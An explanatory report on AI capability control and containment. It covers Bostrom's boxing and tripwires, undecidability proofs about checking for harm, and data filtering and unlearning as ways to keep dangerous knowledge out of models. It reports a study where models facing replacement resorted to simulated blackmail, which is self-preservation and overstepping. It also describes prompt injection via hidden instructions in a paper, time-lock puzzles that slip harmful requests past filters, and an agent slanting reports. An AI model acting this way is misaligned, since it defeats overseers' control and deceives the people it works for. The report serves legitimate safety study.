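# Capability control and architectural containment as approaches to AI safety

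## What do capability control and containment mean?

Capability control and containment are two ways of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system from doing harm. Capability control keeps the system's skills and knowledge below a chosen level so that it is unable to cause the harm. Containment limits the effects the system can have without reducing its skills, for instance by running it on a computer with no outside connection. Both differ from alignment, which is the attempt to give a system the goals its developers intend. They are appealing because they might still work where alignment has failed.

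Capability control and containment matter more now that many AI systems are agents. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a mail account. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, treats this power to act directly on other systems as the main difference between agents and earlier generative AI. It also reports that companies released agents at a sharply increasing rate during 2025.

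A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a system's intelligence puts almost no restriction on which final goals it can have, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be better aligned. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment on misalignment that Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. They gave models access to the email of a fictional firm, where a model could discover that the firm was about to replace it with another AI or change the firm's strategy. In numerous cases the model acted against the firm, sometimes by (simulated) blackmail. The experiment shows that some models will act against a firm when given a motive and access to its email, but it does not measure how often real agents would do so, because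 the situations were invented and Lynch and colleagues called the most extreme of them "highly improbable".

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. No such system exists yet, but writers coined many of this subject's terms with one in mind, so some don't fit today's agents well.

### Ability, permission and motive

A small battery laboratory might use an AI agent to read papers, run code to check the published analyses, and email the team a summary every Friday. The agent can also see the laboratory's unpublished results, which the laboratory wants to keep from competitors. The agent might leak them because it misunderstands a request. A paper might contain hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to forward its files, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent might be misaligned and send the results for some purpose of its own.

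The laboratory could start by limiting what the agent is able to do, choosing a weaker model or one whose training left out some field of knowledge. This would do almost nothing to prevent the leak, because the Friday summary already requires every skill needed to attach a file to a message. It would work much better against a harm such as the agent breaking into the payroll server, which takes specialist knowledge that a battery researcher's assistant does not need. Limits on ability suit harms that require rare skills, provided that the useful work does not require the same ones.

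The laboratory can also limit the agent's permissions, which here means the actions that the surrounding software allows. It can set the agent's mail program to accept only the addresses of team members, and it can run the agent's code in a sandbox, a closed software environment with no route to the network. If the agent then writes to the competitor, the mail program won't send the message, whether the agent acted out of confusion, because of hidden text or for a private purpose. By contrast, an instruction in the agent's prompt not to email outsiders works only through the agent's own inclinations, because the agent can ignore it. Bengio and colleagues put least privilege, the rule that an agent should hold only the permissions its task requires, first among ten principles for managing agents, and they recommend sandboxes to contain mistakes.

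Finally, there are the agent's goals, meaning the ends its behaviour serves, whether or not it feels anything. Its developers can train it to treat unpublished results as confidential, so that it doesn't send the file even though it is able to and the software would allow it. If the training has worked, this is the most flexible arrangement, because the agent can write to a paper's author about a missing figure and still keep the laboratory's secrets. The address list would block that harmless question along with the leak. The weakness of relying on the agent's goals is that the training may not have worked.

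These safeguards differ in how they hold up when circumstances change. Suppose a thief copies the model onto another computer with an unrestricted mail account. The model keeps its goals and still lacks the same skills, at least until the thief retrains it, but the address list no longer restricts it because the list stays in the laboratory. Now suppose the laboratory replaces the model with a stronger one. The old limit on skill is gone by definition, and nobody yet knows much about the new model's goals. The address list still applies, and the concern is whether the new model can find a way around it.

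The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists a similar set of three, framed as conditions for people to lose control of an AI system. The system needs the relevant capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity.

### Bostrom's two families of methods

An influential classification from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides the options into two groups, whereas the example above has three. According to John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom begins with what economists call the principal-agent problem. For example, someone who hires another person to find a house cannot easily check how hard that person looked, and the two want different things. The sponsors of an AI project face this problem with their engineers, and the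 engineers face it with the AI. Bostrom calls the second, stranger version the control problem.

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, describes two families of methods. Capability control methods seek to limit "the system's ability to cause harm", while motivation selection methods seek to shape its motives so that it would not choose to cause harm even if it could.

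Capability control in Bostrom's sense has four members:

- **Boxing** means running the AI in a closed environment with few, guarded channels to the outside. One example is a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio signals; a stricter one is an AI that receives typed questions and may answer only yes or no.
- **Incentive methods** arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its own goals, as when its keepers hand out something it values in return for good work.
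- **Stunting** limits the AI's faculties or its information, for example by giving it slow hardware, little memory, or data about peptide chemistry and nothing else.
- **Tripwires** are automatic checks that shut the AI down if it crosses a set line, such as a detector that reacts to any attempt at radio communication from inside the box.

In Bostrom's main example of an incentive method, the AI's final goal is to collect reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that its keepers made in advance and release one at a time. The first token carries 99% of all the utility the AI can ever get (utility being the score by which it ranks outcomes). The second carries 99% of what then remains, and so on. Suppose cheating brings at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperation keeps the risk below 1%. An AI that always cooperates can expect more than 99% of the utility still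 on offer. An AI that cheats now can expect at most 98.02%, which is 98% of the next token's 99% plus the 1% that all the later tokens are worth together. It therefore does better by cooperating. Because the later tokens are worth so little, the AI also has almost nothing to gain from a long-range plot to seize the whole supply.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the AI's beliefs. Danaher reports that Bostrom himself worries the AI might come to distrust the people who administer the tokens, or fear that someone will replace them, and take precautions that endanger everybody. Danaher also finds the category confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. The token scheme supports his point, since it works only on an AI that somebody has already built to want tokens above everything else.

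Motivation selection also has four members, which Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, goes through in turn:

- **Direct specification** writes the desired rules or goals into the AI outright, in the manner of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.
- **Domesticity** gives the AI goals of small scope, such as answering the question in front of it, so that it has no interest in meddling further afield.
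- **Indirect normativity** gives the AI a procedure for working out what people would want after long reflection, in place of a finished list of values.
- **Augmentation** starts from a being whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human, and raises its intelligence.

According to *Superintelligence 14*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he asks which set of the eight methods suits a given situation, rather than which single one is best. Some of them pair naturally. For example, a boxed AI with domestic goals is confined and also has no reason to leave. Bostrom still ranks the families, and he regards capability control in his sense as a temporary measure.

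### The clash of terms

Boxing is an odd fit for the category of capability control. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, calls boxing a capability control method but defines it as a way of constructing the AI's environment. That definition doesn't mention what the AI can do, and restricting the use of an ability doesn't reduce the ability itself.

Bostrom's usage is defensible. His definition refers to the ability *to cause harm*, and in one legitimate sense of "ability", a pianist without a piano is unable to play. A reader who cares only about whether harm occurs may see no reason to distinguish obstacles inside the system from obstacles outside it.

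Before the book, Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of Bostrom's, had already applied "capability control" to boxing in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on AI systems that only answer questions. His measures under that heading include a concrete bunker, a ban on robotic limbs, and limiting the AI's replies to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Few of them would make the AI less intelligent. Armstrong put methods for catching an AI misbehaving in a separate category, "checks and balances", whereas Bostrom included one such method, tripwires, under capability control.

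Some later writers draw the distinction that the research agent example suggests. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Joe Carlsmith treats an AI's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment, and discusses control of each separately. He divides control of the environment into oversight, which he compares to prison guards who watch and respond, and everything else, which he compares to the prison's bars. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) sort safety methods by whether they act on the AI itself or on the software that carries its actions to the outside world. They compare containment to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what caused the build-up.

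This report uses these terms as the later writers do. *Capability* means what a system could do without outside restrictions, and *capability control* means keeping that below a chosen level. The report labels Bostrom's wider use of the term "in Bostrom's sense". *Containment* means limiting the effects a system can have, whatever its capabilities. It is *architectural containment* when the limit comes from how the system and the software around it are built, rather than from the system's good behaviour. The laboratory's address list is an example. Its limit holds as long as its *trusted base* works correctly. The trusted base is the set of parts the guarantee depends on, which here includes the mail program, the list itself and the operating system, but not the agent. *Oversight* means watching a system's actions or reasoning and stepping in when something is wrong, as when a person reads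 the agent's outgoing mail before releasing it.

On these definitions, Bostrom's first family comes apart.

| Method in Bostrom's sense of capability control | What it could mean for the research agent | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Its code runs on a machine with no network connection | Containment |
| Incentive methods | It earns something it values for each summary that passes a check | None of these: skills and permissions stay the same, and only the payoff changes |
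| Stunting | Its model never learned computer security | Capability control |
| Tripwires | It shuts down on the first attempt to open a network connection | Oversight, in automatic form |

The line between capability control and containment is not always clear. Danaher notes that depriving an AI of data, which Bostrom counts as stunting, looks much like restricting the information that enters a box. A rough test is to ask what happens when someone lifts the restriction. If the laboratory only blocked access to chemistry journals, the agent can read them immediately, and the block was containment. The agent has to learn the subject first if the model's training left chemistry out, which makes the omission capability control. The distinction matters less for a very quick learner, which might need only an afternoon.

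The distinction usually matters, though, because a contained system keeps its abilities. This makes containment attractive to a developer, since the agent in the sandbox can use everything it knows to work on the battery papers. It also makes failure worse than it would be with a weak agent, because a very capable agent that gets past the address list still has all its abilities, including any skills the laboratory never tested for.

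The distinction also affects which arguments apply to which method. Carlsmith points out that some limits on ability are incompatible with superintelligence by definition, since an AI kept below human level at important cognitive tasks would not be superintelligent. Containment involves no such contradiction. Carlsmith thinks a well-hardened environment could in principle hold even a superintelligence, although he expects that building such an environment would take superhuman help from AI that people can trust. Whether he is right depends on how secure the environment can be, so a proof that nobody can keep AI systems weak would not settle it.

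Containment is also limited, because it can stop only harms that have to cross a boundary. Moon and Varshney list examples including unauthorised network traffic, irreversible payments and the destruction of files, and they put truthfulness outside the scope of their method. Suppose the research agent's goal is for the laboratory to abandon a promising electrolyte. It can write a subtly slanted summary and send it on Friday to the people who are supposed to receive it, and the mail program will deliver it as designed.

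## Does mathematics show that containment is impossible?

To stop the slanted summary, the mail program would have to recognise it as harmful. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can recognise harm in every case, and concludes that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof is sound, but the conclusion rests on an unusually demanding definition of containment and is much weaker than the title suggests.

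### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at the first number divisible by both 7 and 11 will finish at 77. A program that starts at 1, keeps adding 2 and stops when it reaches an even number will never finish. These two are easy to judge by reading them, but many programs are much harder. Running a program may not show whether it finishes, because one that is still going after a year might stop a second later.

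The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the result is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure would then be wrong about that program.

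People can still predict what a great many programs will do. Turing's proof shows only that no one method works for all of them.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over to harm by a reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve the old one. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
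2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run T on I, then do something that harms people.
3. T runs in isolation, so it does no harm itself. HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T finishes. It therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker. The verdict reveals whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

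Alfonseca and colleagues then apply this to a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program that a general-purpose computer can. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The result depends on the requirement to allow other actions. A very simple program could prevent all the harm by blocking everything, but it would not meet the definition because it would block harmless actions too.

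The theorem rules out any single procedure that judges every program correctly, but it does not rule out limiting what a system can affect. The proof also does not depend on the program being intelligent, since HaltHarm is two lines long and the same argument applies to phone apps. A more capable AI may well find more ways around its limits, but the halting problem gives no reason to think so.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. But they think it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

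### What the theorem leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues infer that even the best checker must have some small error rate, but the theorem allows for a checker whose only errors are rejections of harmless programs. Such a checker approves only programs it can prove safe. The Linux operating system already includes one, which screens small add-on programs before they run in the system's core.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out the drawbacks of this policy. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code alone whether each may run. Programs are forbidden to open a safe. In one example, a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that no such number exists. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture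 is true, so for now the gatekeeper has to reject it.

Rejecting that program would matter to few people. However, Pérez-Acle proves that every checker of this kind rejects infinitely many safe programs, including one about as long as the checker itself. In tests on toy machines, a crude rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operations never admitted a dangerous one, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the machines grew from three internal states to five. More careful methods did better. They reached a verdict on 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, and every verdict was correct. Because these programs are tiny, the figures can't be used to estimate how much useful work a real checker would reject.

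The theorem also doesn't rule out checking programs that have a time limit. If a program may run for at most an hour, anyone can find out whether it opens the safe in that hour by running it in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can be both always right and much faster than this, because a new version of the contrary program can run the checker on itself and, if the verdict arrives with time to spare, do the opposite. Real computers are finite and therefore checkable in principle, but the same limit on speed makes this little help. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

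This is fairly good news for containment. If forecasting what a program will do is no faster in the worst case than running it, the laboratory might as well run it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. The laboratory's address list already works this way and needs no forecast of the agent's behaviour. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's theorem and a related one by Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. That may be true, but an unpredictable system can still be restricted, just as a lottery machine can only draw the numbers on its balls.

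### Systems that people design to be checkable

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. The impossibility applies to arbitrary AI systems, but developers can instead start from a finite set of parts that they have proved to have the property they want, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems this way, and every one will have the property.

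*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), a preprint by Melo and colleagues, gives the example of an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always finishes because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. Someone could in principle check its output for every possible input, but a prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^8000 possible values, too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to attach a judge, a function that inspects each output as it appears and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. The combined system is guaranteed to meet the judge's criteria, but somebody still has to write criteria that capture what people want.

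An agent may never halt, because it runs a network in a loop, with each output leading to another step. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They say that halting makes a system's alignment checkable in principle but does not make the system aligned, so "resolve" in the later title is too strong.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to them directly in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepting that someone could check one fixed, finite system, although the worst cases would take an impractical amount of computation. But an AI that rewrites its own code keeps becoming a different system. No algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and none can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite.

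This is a serious objection to checking a self-modifying AI once and then leaving it alone, but a weaker one when people control how the AI changes itself. The proof assumes that the AI may change itself in very general ways, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that it may not apply if the AI can make only a small, fixed set of changes. Developers could also halt the system after every change and check it again. Gumbau Mezquita fairly points out that the first option sacrifices generality and the second sacrifices speed, but many developers might accept these limits for a system they did not trust. A machine-checked proof about the surrounding software, like Moon and Varshney's, also avoids the difficulty because it covers every action the software can receive, whichever version of the AI produced it.

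### Weak filters around strong models

Many companies protect their models with filters. A prompt filter is typically a small, fast model that blocks harmful requests before they reach the main model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter of this kind can work reliably.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from the 1990s. These puzzles are quick to make, but opening one takes a set amount of computation that adding computers cannot speed up. An attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like random digits. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attacker can use one to generate an innocent-looking prompt, with those digits as the source of randomness. The main model recovers the digits from the wording, opens the puzzle and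 follows the request. The filter has too little computing time to open the puzzle, so it cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one. It must either let the prompt through or block innocent users as well.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a harmful one among them, and that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way.

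*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the later conference version, defends using a contrived model by arguing that an outside body that can't see inside a model needs a filter that works for any model, so a single counterexample is enough. This argument is good for a regulator dealing with a company's secret model, but weaker for a developer who trained the model and has some idea of how it handles odd inputs. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the result should hold for any filter-based system, which overstates a result about some models as if it covered all of them.

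A separate theorem covers filters on a model's *answers*. It shows that a filter can fail to distinguish harmful answers from safe ones even if it has more computing power than the model. The result depends on how Ball and colleagues define harm. They assume a measure of long-term harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far longer to compute than either of them can run. This might describe a business plan whose consequences emerge over years, but not an email to an outside address. Ball and colleagues themselves say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

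A weak guard around a strong system is vulnerable because it has less computing power, so blocking individual tricks will not remove the weakness. The conference version gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter model with about 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is far smaller than the leading models. A developer can give the guard more computing power. But if the guard becomes as powerful as the model, somebody has to make sure the guard is trustworthy, and Ball and colleagues wonder why anyone would then still use the untrusted model. They conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. This conclusion goes beyond the theorems, which show that judgment from outside the model can fail, but not that judgment built into it would succeed.

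### How much the worst case matters

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, defends studying the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that the hardest case shows the minimum a full solution would require, and that advancing technology will eventually force people to face that case. He also grants that a simple tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified. The systems people have to make decisions about lie between these two.

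Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs to measure how often the obstruction arises by chance. About 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs tested, but watching for 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

That is not reassuring, because AI systems do not write programs at random. A misaligned agent trying to get past a checker would look for programs that the checker handles badly, so the worst case is the right one to consider when the adversary is capable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the general point that a 99.9% score on a safety test is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

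The damage in the worst case depends on what the checker does when it can't decide whether a program is safe. If it rejects every program it can't prove safe, the laboratory loses only some useful work when an agent submits a very difficult one, provided that the checker itself is correct. A prompt filter usually lets through any request it can't identify as an attack, because customers expect answers to ordinary-looking requests, so an undetectable attack gets through. This makes the filtering theorem seem more worrying in practice than the halting theorem, even though its assumptions are narrower.

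It is harder to specify what the checker should forbid. In Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, harm is a single labelled instruction, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that opening the safe is also a specified event, not a model of harm. Even secrecy is harder to check than these events. Pérez-Acle defines it as publishing the same text whichever of two secrets the program holds, and proves that no method can confirm every program that complies and that no method can confirm every program that leaks. The battery laboratory could require its agent to write analysis code in a restricted language that has no command for opening a network connection, and most of the analyses would probably still run. But the laboratory has no similar way to restrict the language of the Friday summary so that the agent cannot write a slanted sentence.

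## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of a model?

A checker has to recognise each harmful program a model writes, so it has much less to do if the model never learned to write them. This is the appeal of capability control, and of the method Bostrom called stunting. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that leaving specialist knowledge out of the training data keeps it out of a model fairly well, and that removing it after training works much less well. Neither method works well on skills that come from general competence, such as finding flaws in software.

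### How a model acquires abilities

A language model starts as a network of parameters set at random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. The model gets better at chemistry because that helps it predict the next token in chemistry papers, without anyone having to decide to teach it the subject.

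After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers questions and refuses some requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes this later training as mostly bringing out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

A model can learn an ability from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues mention the more worrying case of a model trained on virology papers, which may be more useful for harmful work in biology.

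Developers can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by filtering the data before training, or by adjusting the trained model to remove the ability, which is called unlearning. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in the model.

### Leaving documents out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

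O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading.

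Filtering also made the models harder to retrain on the missing subject. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can attempt such retraining, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the alternative safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues had added after pretraining.

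That is a large improvement on a very low starting point. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and they expect an attacker's real obstacle to be finding good training material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had that material could undo the filter with less than $100 of computing. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) doubt that the missing knowledge explains the resistance at all, because they could make an unfiltered model look just as resistant without removing anything from it.

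Retraining is mainly a concern for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a company keeps the parameters on its own servers, outsiders can't retrain the model freely, and an agent running there normally can't retrain itself. Another *Deep Ignorance* result matters more for these models. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, so they could still understand and use facts they lacked once the prompt supplied them.

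Circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model so that its internal processing of a topic goes wrong, did stop the models from using the supplied text. It worked well with filtering, but no combination withstood every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

### Filtering single tokens, and the effect of scale

Rathi and Radford filtered training data by token rather than by document. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. Filtering by document can discard a whole farming article because of two sentences about vaccines, and it misses medical sentences in documents that look harmless overall. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version of the method, the model still read those tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in another, a placeholder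 replaced them.

With the placeholder version, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on questions from medical exams, and one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

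Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filter became more effective as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model of each kind at the largest sizes. Maiwald and colleagues also saw it when they left viral proteins out of the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of text. These results run counter to a common argument that limits on ability become harder to keep as AI grows more capable.

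Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model improves on medical text mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned most of this, so its further improvement depends more on medical facts, which the filter removed.

However, these studies compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, while safety limits are usually set at an absolute level of ability. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins, using a correlation score on which 1 is perfect. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the score by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The gap widened, but the filtered model still improved, so a large enough filtered model might exceed a safety limit that a small one did not.

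The evidence on retraining is less consistent. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover what filtering had kept out, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share. Part of the disagreement may arise because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more training data, which makes any fixed amount of retraining a smaller share, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount. The total cost of retraining rose with size in the protein study, but it was still under $80 for the largest model.

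All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip past the filter. GPT-2, which learned some French this way, is a mild example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. The argument that limits on ability get harder to keep with scale is therefore wrong for filtering at the sizes tested so far, but nobody has published a comparable test on the leading models.

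Scale causes other problems too. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate, but it removes more useful text. They labelled their data with help from models much more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Filtering is still easier than outwitting an AI, because the text doesn't adapt to the filter.

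Developers may also become less willing to discard text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text, not dangerous text. It suggests that with enough computing power, models may do better with no filter at all. Some models benefited even from documents whose words were in random order. If every document has some value, any safety filter makes a model somewhat worse, and a strict one that removes a tenth of the data could make it considerably worse.

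### Removing knowledge after training

A developer may discover a dangerous ability only when testing the finished model, and training a replacement from scratch is very expensive. Unlearning would be much more convenient, because it adjusts the existing model until it does badly on the unwanted subject.

So far, attempts to remove abilities from models have not had lasting results. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested a range of methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. No method met all three of their criteria, which were to remove only the target, survive tampering and leave neighbouring skills alone. In one set of five attempts to remove Perl, every attempt did unacceptable damage to the model's skill in another language, Bash,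 before removing enough of the Perl, even though the training had included Bash among the skills to protect. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning is not enough on its own to justify releasing a model's parameters.

The likely reason is that unlearning usually hides an ability instead of destroying it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found the same weakness in an idealised case. They trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, and a little further training still reversed the effect. They had more success training a fresh model to imitate one that had been through unlearning. The fresh model learned the wanted behaviour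 without the unwanted ability, much as a model trained on filtered data would. The extra round of training makes this less convenient than unlearning alone.

The argument about scale fits unlearning much better than filtering. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with a leading unlearning method. In their largest models, undoing the unlearning took about a thirteenth as much retraining as undoing the effect of the best token filter, and the gap grew with model size.

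Some newer methods act during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, in which the training program repeatedly pushes the model away from the unwanted subject while the model learns everything else. In the largest models tested, a model trained with filtering alone learned to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model after about 100,000 tokens of such text. Adding suppression raised that to about 2.1 million, which *DETER* still describes as small in absolute terms. Both numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests were different. Learning to predict medical text this well is probably much easier than learning to answer expert questions about it.

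Roland and colleagues instead confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can switch off. They add small modules to the model, and when it trains on virology papers, much of what it learns is stored in the virology module. They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. With a module switched off, the model had about as little knowledge of that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out. One training run replaced five, because the developer could offer different combinations of modules to different users.

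Modules also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data, the filtered model learned most of the unwanted knowledge, while the modules still captured much of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method, used to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, similarly tolerates labelling errors.

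### Abilities that resist removal

Modules partly address what Roland and colleagues call the dual-use dilemma. Much of the knowledge that helps a scientist make a vaccine would also help someone make a biological weapon, so removing it from everyone's model would also make the model less useful for vaccine research. With modules, a developer could give a hospital laboratory access to virology knowledge without giving it to the general public. But Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when the dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

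Hacking is an example of a dangerous ability that a model can gain from general training. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the model's limited release, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), which relays a post by Anthropic's own testers, adds that the improvements that helped the model repair flaws also helped it exploit them. Both tasks begin with finding the flaw. A filter could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but removing the ability to read code closely would ruin the model's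 ability to program.

Anthropic has since dealt with the problem mainly by controlling access. The system card for its next such model (Anthropic, 2026) describes releasing the model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Since the two are configurations of one model, both presumably have the skills for those tasks, so the safeguards are closer to a limit on permissions than to capability control.

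Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can produce toxic language or go along with a harmful request without knowing anything in particular. The same reasoning applies to persuasion, planning and deception, which would be useful to a misaligned agent. These skills appear throughout novels, histories and office email, so a filter that removed every example would leave too little text to train a capable language model.

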